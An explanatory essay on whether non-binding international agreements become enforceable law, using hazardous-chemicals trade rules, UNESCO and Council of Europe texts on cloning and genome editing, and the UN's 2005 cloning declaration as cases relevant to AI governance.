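# Do non-binding international AI agreements become enforceable? The record of human cloning and genome editing

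## Soft law, hard law and how one turns into the other

Soft law is a written commitment or standard that its makers want people to follow but that is not legally binding. Examples include United Nations General Assembly declarations, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and AI companies' voluntary safety promises. Hard law is a treaty, statute or regulation that binds those it covers. A soft-law text hardens when its content becomes a binding rule.

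There is a great deal of soft law on human cloning, the editing of human embryos and artificial intelligence. International bodies began writing declarations on human genetics in the 1990s, and the UN adopted one on cloning in 2005 after its members failed to agree on a treaty. The AI texts came later and faster, and they include the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Enough time has now passed to see which of the texts on human genetics and cloning ended up in law.

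### What the texts are about

Reproductive cloning means creating a cloned human embryo to bring a child to birth. The usual method is to replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, which is how Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996.

Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, begins with the same laboratory step as reproductive cloning, but scientists then study the embryo or take stem cells from it instead of starting a pregnancy. A legislature that wants to ban only reproductive cloning therefore has to ban transferring the embryo to a womb. Some governments reject this approach because they object to creating the embryo at all.

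Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that people then use to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Isasi explains in *Human Gene Editing* that the same tools, such as CRISPR/Cas9, also work on ordinary body cells. Patients do not pass those changes on to their children. The birth of twin girls from edited embryos became public in 2018.

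Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anyone who drafts a binding rule for it has to pick a threshold, such as an amount of training computation. The threshold soon becomes outdated, because a model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later.

### Degrees of hardness

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that negotiators can make an agreement more or less binding in several ways, even though a judge will later treat the text as either law or not law. They adopt a scheme from the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who grade agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is whether the text legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply the rules.

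Hard law in the fullest sense scores high on all three dimensions, and international trade law comes closest to it. An agreement becomes softer as soon as it weakens on any one of them. A treaty can formally bind its parties but be so vague that each may do as it likes, while a company's voluntary policy can set exact tests and thresholds without binding anyone. If the question is whether a text became enforceable, it has to be classified by obligation, so the vague treaty counts as hard law and the exact policy as soft law. The other two dimensions show what a rule may lose when it becomes law. For example, a parliament can turn a precise guideline into a vague duty that no agency polices, which makes it hard law in name but hardens little else about it.

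Governments that want a rule may choose a non-binding declaration because it is quicker and easier to negotiate than a treaty and avoids ratification at home. A treaty on a changing technology may fix the wrong rule and is difficult to amend. Abbott and Snidal also expect soft law where many parties are involved, where the subject is politically charged and where the burdens would fall unevenly. Loose wording lets governments that disagree sign the same text. A declaration is also easier to abandon, because a state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation and may face sanctions, whereas a state that drifts away from a declaration faces much milder consequences. Defenders of soft law add that governments sometimes promise more when they do not have to worry about enforcement.

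Signing a treaty gives other states evidence of a government's intentions because reneging has serious consequences, so signing an agreement that a government can abandon with few consequences gives them correspondingly weak evidence.

### Five routes to enforceability

Diplomats usually think of soft law becoming hard law through a later treaty. Governments try a voluntary rule, find it acceptable and then negotiate a binding version. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, cites the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a text that began without legal force. Two binding covenants followed in 1966. Treaties are slow, though, and bind only the states that join. Many also need national legislation before they apply to a laboratory or a company.

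A national parliament can copy the content of a soft-law text into its own statute without a treaty. One country can do this alone, and its police, prosecutors and courts can then enforce the rule. The rule largely applies only within that country, unless others copy it too.

A regulator or funder may not need a new statute to incorporate a guideline into its requirements. An agency that already licenses fertility clinics can make compliance with a professional guideline a condition of the licence, and a research council can write the same guideline into its grant terms. The guideline stays voluntary for everyone else, but a clinic or grantee that breaches it can lose its licence or funding, which may be a heavier penalty than a fine. Journals and insurers have similar power over those who need them, and Wallach and colleagues count ethical conditions for publication and requirements for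 insurance cover as forms of soft law.

Courts can also give effect to a soft text that nobody has enacted. Shaffer and Pollack note that a non-binding instrument can influence how a judge reads a binding one. They also reproduce a classification by the lawyer Christine Chinkin, in which a soft text may serve as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In Chinkin's scheme, a state may also acquire an obligation by going along with a text for long enough. These effects are hard to predict because they depend on somebody bringing a case.

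The remaining route, enforcing a public promise under existing law, matters mostly for companies. A firm that publishes a promise and breaks it may have misled its customers or investors, and consumer-protection and securities laws punish misleading statements on almost any subject. Because the offence is deception, a firm that openly withdraws its promise before acting against it has a good defence. This route therefore protects the public from false assurances better than it holds companies to their commitments.

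### When a soft text blocks or delays a law

Most scholars have treated hard and soft law either as alternatives or as complements, with declarations preparing the way for treaties. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use one to undermine the other, and that this depends on whether states disagree over who gains and who loses. Where powerful states want roughly the same thing, soft law tends to lead to hard law or to fill in its details. Where they disagree, and several international bodies cover the same subject, a government that dislikes a binding rule in one body can try to weaken it by sponsoring a non-binding text in another. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. Once delegates expect their guideline to count in a legal dispute elsewhere, they bargain over it as hard as they would over a treaty,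 and the forum loses the informal exchange that made it useful.

Soft law can delay binding rules even when nobody intends it to. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes iterative soft law, which advances by stages towards a binding instrument, from substitutive soft law, which takes the place of enforcement. His iterative examples include the non-binding data-protection frameworks that existed for decades before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With substitutive soft law, governments meet, declare a matter urgent, create nothing that could act on it and meet again. Floridi compares the result to monetary inflation, with each new declaration worth less than the one before. Companies learn that nothing will follow, while the public assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners use up their time on drafting panels,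 and politicians answer demands for legislation by pointing to the latest declaration.

He offers four signs for telling the two apart while a text is still in draft:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- an explicit statement that the text prepares for a binding one, with a timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- some duty to monitor or report, however slight.

Floridi thinks that a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and that a text with all four can still fail if political will collapses. He classes the best-known international AI declarations as substitutive, from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation to the New Delhi summit's 2026 declaration, but makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

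The checklist is useful, but people can apply it differently. Floridi finds no monitoring mechanism in UNESCO's recommendation, whereas Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, writes that it requires member states to submit periodic reports on implementation. Floridi's larger thesis, that repeated declarations make a binding law less likely, rests mainly on analogies with psychological research on false alarms and with the technology industry's roughly fifteen years of failed self-regulation. He says that a record of successive declarations raising the odds of a binding agreement would refute it.

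### A complete case: hazardous chemicals, 1985 to 2004

World trade in chemicals grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, and many importing countries lacked the expertise to judge the chemicals they received. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides, which Hough says was inspired by Bhopal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with its London Guidelines on chemicals. In 1989 the two organisations added a new procedure, called prior informed consent, to both texts. It was based on the principle that nobody should ship a listed chemical to a country against its government's decision.

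The *Overview of the Prior Informed Consent and Information Exchange Procedures* (UNEP and FAO, 1995) describes how the procedure worked. Each participating government named a national authority. A chemical became eligible for the list once one country had banned or severely restricted it for health or environmental reasons. If the bans dated from before 1992, five countries were needed. The secretariat then sent every authority a guidance document on the chemical's uses and dangers, and the authority had 90 days to reply. It could accept imports, refuse them, accept them on conditions or give an interim answer. The secretariat circulated the replies every six months, and exporting governments were supposed to make sure their companies respected them. A country that refused imports had to apply the same decision to its own manufacturers. The first guidance documents, on DDT and five other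 pesticides, went out in September 1991. By December 1995, 144 countries were taking part, and the leading industry associations supported the scheme.

The voluntary UNEP and FAO procedure first gained legal force when European governments copied it into European Community law. On 23 July 1992, three years after the procedure began, they adopted the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2455/92* (1992). One of its stated purposes was to apply the procedure, and an annex contained the international list of chemicals. The regulation required exporters in the Community to comply with the importing country's decision and member states to take legal or administrative action against infringements.

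The treaty took much longer. At the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992, governments adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan. The official history of the Rotterdam Convention traces the treaty to a call in chapter 19 of the plan for a binding instrument by 2000, although the wording in Agenda 21 is more guarded and treats mandatory application as a possibility. During the talks, which ran from March 1996 to March 1998, Reynolds (1997) reported in *International Pesticide Trade* that the most frequent criticism of the existing texts was that they were voluntary and lacked enforcement. Governments adopted the convention in Rotterdam on 10 September 1998 and applied its rules voluntarily until it entered into force on 24 February 2004, more than eighteen years after the FAO's code.

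The binding text clearly builds on the voluntary one. The preamble to UNEP's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1998) names the voluntary procedure and both documents it came from. Under Article 8, the parties carried over chemicals from the voluntary list if they met the treaty's criteria. Governments that had already filed import decisions did not have to file them again. The important change is in Article 11, which requires an exporting state to take legal or administrative measures to make its exporters comply with each importing country's decision within six months of receiving it.

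By Floridi's signs, the 1989 procedure was a promising candidate for becoming hard law. It gave named authorities specific tasks with deadlines, and the six-monthly circulars amounted to regular reporting. There was no timeline for a binding version until Rio.

### Four tests

Four questions separate a soft text that mattered from one that merely came first:

1. Uptake: did a binding law take over the wording or content of the text?
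2. Penalty: does a breach now carry one?
3. Conduct: did the people or organisations concerned change what they do?
4. Attribution: is there evidence that the law or the change in conduct came from the text and would not have happened anyway?

A non-binding agreement can succeed in some ways and fail in others. Companies may change their conduct even though no law requires it, and a parliament may copy a declaration almost word for word into a statute that nobody enforces.

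The chemicals procedure meets the test for uptake, and also the test for penalty, at least in the European Community, where member states had to act against infringements. Its effect on conduct is less clear. Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, found that the treaty procedure had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent, but warned that a scheme meant to improve decisions is difficult to judge by counting pesticide poisonings. He was writing four years before the treaty came into force, when governments were still applying its rules voluntarily, so the improvement he found probably owed more to better-designed rules than to legal obligation.

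Attribution is the hardest of the four. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. A government that agrees only to what it already planned to do will comply perfectly, even though signing did not change its conduct.

A declaration and a law may also resemble each other because both responded to the same alarming event. After such an event, diplomats start on a declaration while legislators start on a bill. Even if the bill passes a year after the declaration and closely resembles it, the event may have prompted both. Biotechnology is prone to this. Isasi recalled the wave of policies that followed Dolly's birth and the first human embryonic stem cell line, and predicted another reaction after the birth of the edited twins.

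Some evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. An odd definition or unusual procedure that appears in both texts is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared ban on reproductive cloning, which any law against the practice would contain. Drafting records also help, as do preambles that cite the earlier text. If governments that rejected a declaration legislated just as often as those that endorsed it, the declaration probably had little effect.

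The chemicals case is unusually strong on this test because the treaty took its system of national authorities, guidance documents and import decisions from the non-binding text, along with the files governments had built up under it. After Bhopal, some international rule on pesticides may have been likely whatever the FAO and UNEP did, but the disaster doesn't explain why the treaty used that particular system. We can't tell from the record whether governments would have agreed on some other treaty without the non-binding text.

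## The 1997 UNESCO declaration and the European treaty on human cloning

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that it had cloned Dolly the sheep. Within eleven months two international organisations had written rules against cloning people. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration in November. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty protocol for signature the following January. Only the protocol is legally binding, and only on states that ratify it, so the pair comes close to a controlled comparison of non-binding and binding rules.

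UNESCO and the Council of Europe were both already at work before the news about Dolly. In 1993 UNESCO had set up its International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts whose first big task was a declaration on the human genome. The Council of Europe had finished its main treaty on biomedicine in November 1996, three months before the news. Dolly accounts for the European protocol on cloning, and probably for the mention of cloning in the UNESCO declaration, but not for everything else in the two texts.

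### What UNESCO's members declared

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) has 25 articles, on subjects including human dignity, consent, genetic discrimination, freedom of research and help for developing countries. Article 11 states that practices violating human dignity "shall not be permitted" and gives reproductive cloning as its only example. It also invites states and international organisations to cooperate in identifying such practices and in taking the necessary measures, nationally or internationally.

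The drafters did not define reproductive cloning, name anyone who had to forbid it, or suggest a penalty or a deadline, although the first half of the declaration's article on cloning is worded like a statute. They also left out research cloning, which allowed governments with opposite views of the embryo to accept the article.

The declaration is weaker on heritable changes. It mentions them only in Article 24, which lists the tasks of the International Bioethics Committee. One task is to advise on practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions", meaning heritable changes. The article gives the committee a question to study but does not require any government to act.

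UNESCO's member states adopted the declaration unanimously at the General Conference on 11 November 1997. They also passed a resolution committing states to promote its principles and encourage their implementation, and UNESCO described the result as a moral commitment. The UN General Assembly later endorsed the text. The declaration partly meets Floridi's checklist for effective soft law because it gave follow-up work to a named committee, but it set no timetable for a binding version.

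### What the European treaty requires

The Council of Europe's treaty is the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where it opened for signature on 4 April 1997. It came into force on 1 December 1999. Article 13 allows interventions that modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The parties to the convention thus prohibited germline changes, whereas UNESCO's members only asked a committee to consider them. *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described deliberate germline editing as crossing "a line viewed as ethically inviolable".

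The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998 and came into force on 1 March 2001. Its preamble refers to recent work on cloning mammals. Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and defines genetically identical as sharing the same nuclear genes. Without that definition, a defendant could argue that a clone made by the method used to create Dolly the sheep was not an exact copy, because it also inherits a little DNA from outside the egg's nucleus.

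The protocol leaves each country to define "human being." When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it took the term to mean only a person who has been born. Under that interpretation, the protocol does not cover research cloning. Vague wording kept the signatories in agreement, as it had at UNESCO, even though the protocol is a treaty.

Ratification does not by itself create a crime; Article 1 of the convention requires each party to give the treaty effect in its own law. Under Article 23, each party must provide court protection that can prevent or stop a breach at short notice. Article 25 requires appropriate sanctions, which each parliament chooses. Supervision of the states themselves is light. The Council of Europe's Secretary General may ask a party to explain how its law implements the convention. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on what the text means,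 though it turned down the first request it received, in 2021. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the convention combines high obligation with low delegation.

According to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), 31 states had ratified the convention by 14 November 2025 and 24 had ratified the cloning protocol. The Council has 46 members. Armenia joined the convention in October 2025, but no state has ratified the protocol since Türkiye in 2017. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed both texts but have ratified neither. France and Denmark ratified only the convention. The United Kingdom, Germany, Austria, Belgium and Ireland have signed neither. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States were also eligible to sign, but none has.

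Britain and Germany are the two most prominent countries outside the convention. The usual explanation is that Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too lax. British law lets scientists create embryos for research, which Article 18 forbids. German critics objected that the convention permitted some research on people who cannot consent.

A binding text is also hard to change. In November 2020 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee began re-examining Article 13 in the light of new editing tools such as CRISPR. It decided in June 2021, as the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* (2021) records, to leave the article as it was and to clarify some terms. The clarifications followed a year later in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022):

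- Article 13 applies to research as well as to clinical treatment.
- Nobody may use eggs, sperm or embryos for procreation after an intervention that seeks to introduce a heritable change.
- Research that modifies embryos or reproductive cells not meant for procreation needs approval from an ethics or regulatory body.
- "Disease" has its ordinary medical meaning, as in the World Health Organization's classification, so enhancement is not a permitted purpose.

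So the ban on heritable editing stands, and laboratory work on embryos can continue where national law allows it.

Mitochondrial replacement is a harder case because lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 covers mitochondrial DNA. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo, so that she does not pass on a disease carried in her mitochondrial DNA, which lies outside the nucleus. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. Britain, which Article 13 does not bind, legalised the technique in 2015. Greece is a party to the treaty, but a fertility clinic there announced a birth from a version of the technique in 2019.

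### National bans before and after Dolly

If the declaration or the protocol caused national bans, the bans should mostly come after 1997, and states that joined the protocol should be more likely to have them. Neither pattern is clear in the best-known laws.

| Place | Ban on human cloning | Position on the 1998 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria (Australian state) | 1984 | Australia has not signed |
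| Spain | 1988; criminal penalty added in 1995 | Ratified in 2000 |
| Germany | 1990 | Not signed |
| Argentina | March 1997, by decree | Not a party |
| United Kingdom | 2001 | Not signed |
| Australia (federal) | 2002 | Not signed |
| Canada | 2004 | Not signed |
| France | 2004 | Signed in 1998, not ratified |

The early laws came out of the debate about test-tube babies. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 sets a maximum of five years in prison for producing an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. A separate section sets the same maximum for altering human germ-line DNA. Germany had criminal penalties for both practices more than six years before Dolly the sheep was announced, and it still has them, though it has not signed the treaty.

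Argentina's government issued its decree about two weeks after the news from Roslin and eight months before UNESCO's members voted, which shows how fast a country could react to the cloned sheep alone. Japan, also outside the treaty, passed a criminal ban in 2000.

These eight are not a fair sample because they are mostly large or rich jurisdictions with their own bioethics commissions. The protocol may have mattered more to smaller states that had no cloning law of their own. Still, a government did not need the treaty to ban cloning. France, which never ratified the protocol, punishes reproductive cloning with up to thirty years in prison.

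The French law, however, is some of the best evidence that the protocol had influence. It prohibits any intervention meant to bring about the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. The wording is very close to that of the protocol, which France had signed six years earlier, and it is an unusual way to define cloning. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that most national laws refer instead to the laboratory technique, somatic cell nuclear transfer, and so miss newer methods. The protocol may in turn have taken the phrase "living or dead" from national law, since the German Act of 1990 already contained a close equivalent.

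The protocol and its parent convention also influenced European Union law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and binding since 2009, prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings in Article 3. In the official explanations published with the Charter, the drafters wrote that the article's principles were already in the Council of Europe's convention and protocol and that they did not mean to depart from them. Germany, which signed neither the convention nor the protocol, is therefore subject to a closely related ban whenever it applies EU law. Langlois points out that the Charter does not bind member states in other cases.

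### Britain: a ban in two weeks

Britain is the best case for studying the declaration's effect separately from the European treaty's, because it rejoined UNESCO in July 1997, in time for the unanimous vote on the declaration, but stayed out of the treaty. It passed a criminal ban four years after the vote, and the reasons appear in some detail in the parliamentary record.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use an embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Parliament defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". It also specifically banned one form of cloning, which was replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The Roslin scientists had used an unfertilised egg instead, so their method involved no fertilisation and did not start with an embryo.

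The gap was known by 1997, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended changing the definition, as the MP Lynne Jones (2001) recalled in *Human Cloning*. Ministers relied on legal advice from that year that a court would look to the purpose of the Act and treat cloned embryos as covered. In December 2000, when the Commons debated regulations to widen embryo research, a health minister told MPs that human reproductive cloning "is illegal; it will stay illegal", according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament.

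The ProLife Alliance, a small party opposed to abortion and embryo research, went to court to show that the law did not cover cloned embryos, and won on 15 November 2001. Mr Justice Crane acknowledged that the government had a "powerful case" but read the definition literally and held that an embryo made without fertilisation fell outside the Act. The ruling meant that anyone in Britain could now create a cloned embryo and place it in a woman without a licence and without committing an offence under the Act.

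This was urgent because the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had said publicly that he intended to clone a baby, and on 25 November an American company announced that it had cloned human embryos. The government introduced its bill in the House of Lords the next day. The minister, Lord Hunt, explained that the government would normally have waited for its appeal, but that the risk of an unregulated attempt was too great (Hansard, 2001). The Lords passed the bill in a day without amendment, and the Commons passed it on 29 November, fourteen days after the ruling. It became law on 4 December as the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001.

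The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The wording of the offence does not include "cloning". Lord Hunt explained that such terms meant different things to different people and that the science was changing, so the drafters defined the offence only by how the embryo was created. Embryos created by fertilisation came under the 1990 Act, which allowed the regulator to refuse a licence.

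Opponents complained that the bill was rushed and incomplete. Baroness Knight argued that it would not stop anyone from creating cloned embryos, exporting them, or implanting them in an animal or an artificial womb. The government had deliberately not banned research cloning because it wanted to license it.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and in 2003 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the 1990 Act had always covered cloned embryos. That let the regulator license research cloning. In *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, Quintavalle objected on behalf of the ProLife Alliance that Parliament had clearly intended to ban all human cloning. In 2008 Parliament repealed the 2001 Act and replaced it with a general rule about which embryos may be placed in a woman.

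UNESCO's declaration does not appear in this chain of events. Lord Hunt's speech introducing the bill covered the history back to 1982 and mentioned the Roslin Institute, the court ruling, the American announcement and the concern of Parliament and the public. He called reproductive cloning "universally condemned", which might indirectly reflect UNESCO's unanimous declaration, but he cited no international text. The idea of a specific ban was not new either. Five days earlier, according to Hansard (2001), he had reminded peers that it was in the Labour Party's election manifesto, and a questioner had traced it to the Donaldson report, by an expert group under the Chief Medical Officer. The offence, with its test of fertilisation, addresses a problem in a British statute and resembles neither UNESCO's wording nor the protocol's.

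From 1997 to 2001, British ministers believed that their law already complied with Article 11, so they had no reason to act on the declaration, however seriously they took it.

### The declaration where there was no law

The declaration offered more to countries that had no rules on cloning. Langlois studied what happened at UNESCO afterwards, using its records and observing its bioethics meetings in 2010 and 2011. After adopting two more declarations, in 2003 and 2005, UNESCO announced a "normative pause" to concentrate on getting the existing texts taken up regionally and nationally. The pause was brief, and in 2008 the Director-General asked the International Bioethics Committee to consider whether the world needed a binding convention on cloning. The UN General Assembly had tried to agree on one but settled for a declaration in 2005.

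The committee's working group recommended a convention in 2008, called it premature in 2009, and in 2010 asked for a convention or a moratorium. The independent experts were mostly in favour at that point, but the government representatives, who sat on a separate committee, were not. The United States, Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were, although Germany had been one of the two countries that first proposed a treaty at the UN in 2001. In 2011 the working group drafted a statement that the existing non-binding rules were insufficient and that developing countries without regulations particularly needed something stronger. By then the experts were divided too, and the committee did not adopt the statement.

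In 2015 the experts again recommended a legally binding ban. This time the government representatives called the recommendations "pertinent and timely", but nobody began drafting one. The committee's work programme for 2016–2017 did not mention cloning.

This is only indirect evidence of the declaration's effect on national law, but it is discouraging. Thirteen years after the declaration, UNESCO's own advisers were still describing countries with no law on reproductive cloning, the one practice the declaration had told states not to permit. The working group wanted a new treaty, which gave it some reason to overstate the old text's failure, so its judgement should be discounted somewhat. But the absence of laws in these countries was not disputed, and several government delegates also argued that countries without bioethics institutions needed help.

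Langlois reports other reasons for the weak uptake of UNESCO's bioethics texts. Academic bioethicists questioned whether the committee was expert or representative enough. Bargaining between states made the 2005 declaration on bioethics vague on the beginning and end of life, and the declaration omitted stem cell research. Some scholars still defend declarations because they are addressed to every member state, while a convention binds only the states that join. Langlois suggests that sharing national laws and testing them against scenarios might help countries without legislation as much as a treaty would.

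### Applying the four tests

No national cloning law clearly took its content from the UNESCO declaration. The later statutes in the table do not refer to it, and its central rule is so general that a law could agree with it without being based on it. The European protocol has a stronger record. French law uses nearly identical wording, and the protocol is an acknowledged source for the EU Charter. The protocol's 24 parties are also legally required to implement it in their own law.

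A breach of the declaration carries no penalty. The Oviedo Convention requires parties to provide sanctions, so a scientist who cloned a child in a party state should face whatever penalty national law provides. A state that failed to legislate would face little more than questions from the Secretary General.

No one has shown that a cloned child has ever been born. This probably has more to do with biology than with compliance with either text. Langlois found that people on both sides of the ethical argument mostly agreed that cloning a human would be unsafe, given the poor results in animals. Doctors in countries without a ban have held back too. Heritable genome editing became feasible sooner, and the edited twins whose birth became public in 2018 were born in China, which is a UNESCO member but has not joined the European treaty.

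The present evidence does not show that the declaration led countries to ban reproductive cloning. Germany and Spain legislated before it, Argentina was responding to Dolly, and Britain acted because of a court ruling. The protocol influenced the wording of some laws and perhaps led some smaller states that joined it to legislate. But Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan banned reproductive cloning without joining it, while the United States also stayed out and has no federal ban. The case for binding law here therefore rests more on how countries defined the offence than on whether they had one.

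## The failed United Nations cloning treaty and the declaration of 2005

The European protocol did not cover most of the world. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, with UNESCO's 1997 declaration as their precedent. Hardly any government defended the practice and few scientists wanted to try it, so a treaty looked achievable. Almost four years later the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted by a divided vote. Several countries that allowed research cloning said the declaration would not change their policy.

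### Two rival treaties

In December 2001, the Assembly acted on the Franco-German request by setting up an Ad Hoc Committee, open to every member state, to work out a mandate for the negotiations. According to the UN's chronology, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the committee was at first supposed to produce only a list of existing international texts and a list of legal issues for the treaty to cover. It met for a week in February and March 2002, beginning with a day of evidence from five experts, and a working group continued the work in September. Treaty negotiations could start once the Assembly had agreed on a mandate, but it never did.

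The treaty failed because governments disagreed about research cloning. France and Germany had proposed banning only reproductive cloning, which everyone condemned. Other governments, led by Costa Rica and the United States, wanted to ban all human cloning. Langlois explains that some of them feared a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning. If a human life begins with the embryo, such a treaty would let scientists create cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them. Governments that permitted research cloning, or thought they might, could not sign a treaty against it. Both sides therefore preferred having no treaty to accepting the one the other side wanted.

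The dispute went to the Assembly's Legal Committee, where every member state has a seat. In November 2002 the committee had two competing resolutions and postponed the decision for a year. By October 2003 Costa Rica had written a complete draft convention against all forms of cloning. A resolution for a total ban had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy, Spain, the Philippines and many countries in Africa and Latin America. Fourteen states sponsored the rival resolution, including Belgium, Brazil, China, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom. France and Germany sponsored neither.

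On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the whole subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All fourteen sponsors of the narrower text voted to postpone, as did France and Germany, which had proposed the narrower treaty. None of the 45 sponsors of the total ban voted to postpone. The advocates of a narrow treaty probably preferred delay because they feared losing a direct vote. In December the full Assembly, without a vote, shortened the delay to one year.

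The October 2004 debate repeated the same arguments. According to a United Nations press release, Namibia's representative argued that countries wanting a comprehensive ban could enact one at home. On 19 November the Legal Committee avoided another close vote by giving up on a treaty and agreeing to write a declaration. Italy supplied the draft, which replaced both treaty resolutions.

### The votes of 2005

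A working group had three days in February 2005 to finish the declaration. Its chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, proposed his own text, then withdrew it. Honduras reintroduced the text under its own name, according to the United Nations summary record, and Belgium proposed three amendments. The committee voted on the text and the amendments on 18 February, and the General Assembly voted on the resulting text on 8 March.

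| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the treaty for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Vote on the Honduran text before the Italian one | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| 18 February 2005 | Quote UNESCO's ban on reproductive cloning in the preamble | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| 18 February 2005 | Delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 |
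| 18 February 2005 | Replace the paragraph on cloning | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Send the declaration to the Assembly | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

Delegates kept the paragraph on cloning by a margin of three votes. Forty-seven voted against even quoting Article 11 of a UNESCO declaration that the Assembly had endorsed in 1998, presumably because the article singles out reproductive cloning. Delegates were no longer arguing about legal obligations, but they fought over the wording as hard as Shaffer and Pollack would predict.

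Another 36 countries were absent on 8 March, and only 84 of the UN's 191 members voted for the declaration. Seven delegations, including those of Russia and Nigeria, said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have brought the total to 91, still less than half the membership. Germany had voted in favour in committee, but its representative said there that it was not a day to celebrate.

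### What "inasmuch as" means

The declaration's main sentence calls on governments to outlaw all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. If "inasmuch as" means "because", the sentence declares that all cloning violates human dignity and calls on states to ban all of it. But the phrase can also mean "to the extent that". In that case, a state should ban whichever forms violate human dignity, and is free to decide that research cloning does not.

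"Human life" is ambiguous in the same way, since governments disagree about whether it includes cloned embryos. South Africa abstained, and its delegate said that therapeutic cloning aims to protect human life and is therefore consistent with the declaration, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, a republished UN news report. Russia supported the text but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning.

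Supporters of a total ban ignored the ambiguity. C-Fam, an anti-abortion group that lobbies at the UN, called the vote a historic pro-life victory in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* and quoted Costa Rica's ambassador on the declaration's "undeniable moral and political authority". The Washington Times (2005) quoted President George W. Bush as saying that the United States and the international community "have now spoken clearly", and reported that American diplomats had worked for the text behind the scenes.

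Vague drafting lost the declaration support in 2005, although it usually attracts signatures, as it had at UNESCO in 1997. The British delegate acknowledged that supporters called the reference to human life ambiguous, but would not vote for a text that others could interpret as a call for a total ban. France, Japan and China gave similar reasons. By then each side had spent three years learning how the other would use the wording.

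### Who considered themselves bound

The explanations of vote, which appear in United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), are unusually frank for a UN meeting:

- Belgium said that the divided vote weakened the text's validity and that it did not feel bound by it.
- The United Kingdom said that the declaration was non-binding, reflected no consensus and would not affect British stem cell research.
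- China said that the text was not legally binding on its government, which would go on opposing reproductive cloning and strictly controlling therapeutic cloning.
- South Korea said that each state should interpret "human life" for itself, and that its own law already controlled research strictly.

All four condemned reproductive cloning in the same debate or had already banned it. Britain urged every state to legislate against it quickly.

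The United States drew the opposite conclusion. A spokesperson for its UN mission said the declaration was "stating very clearly" that member states should outlaw all cloning practices, as reported in CORDIS's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*. The declaration supports the US view on legislation, since it asks states to pass national laws without delay, but whether those laws should cover all cloning depends on how one reads the phrase "inasmuch as".

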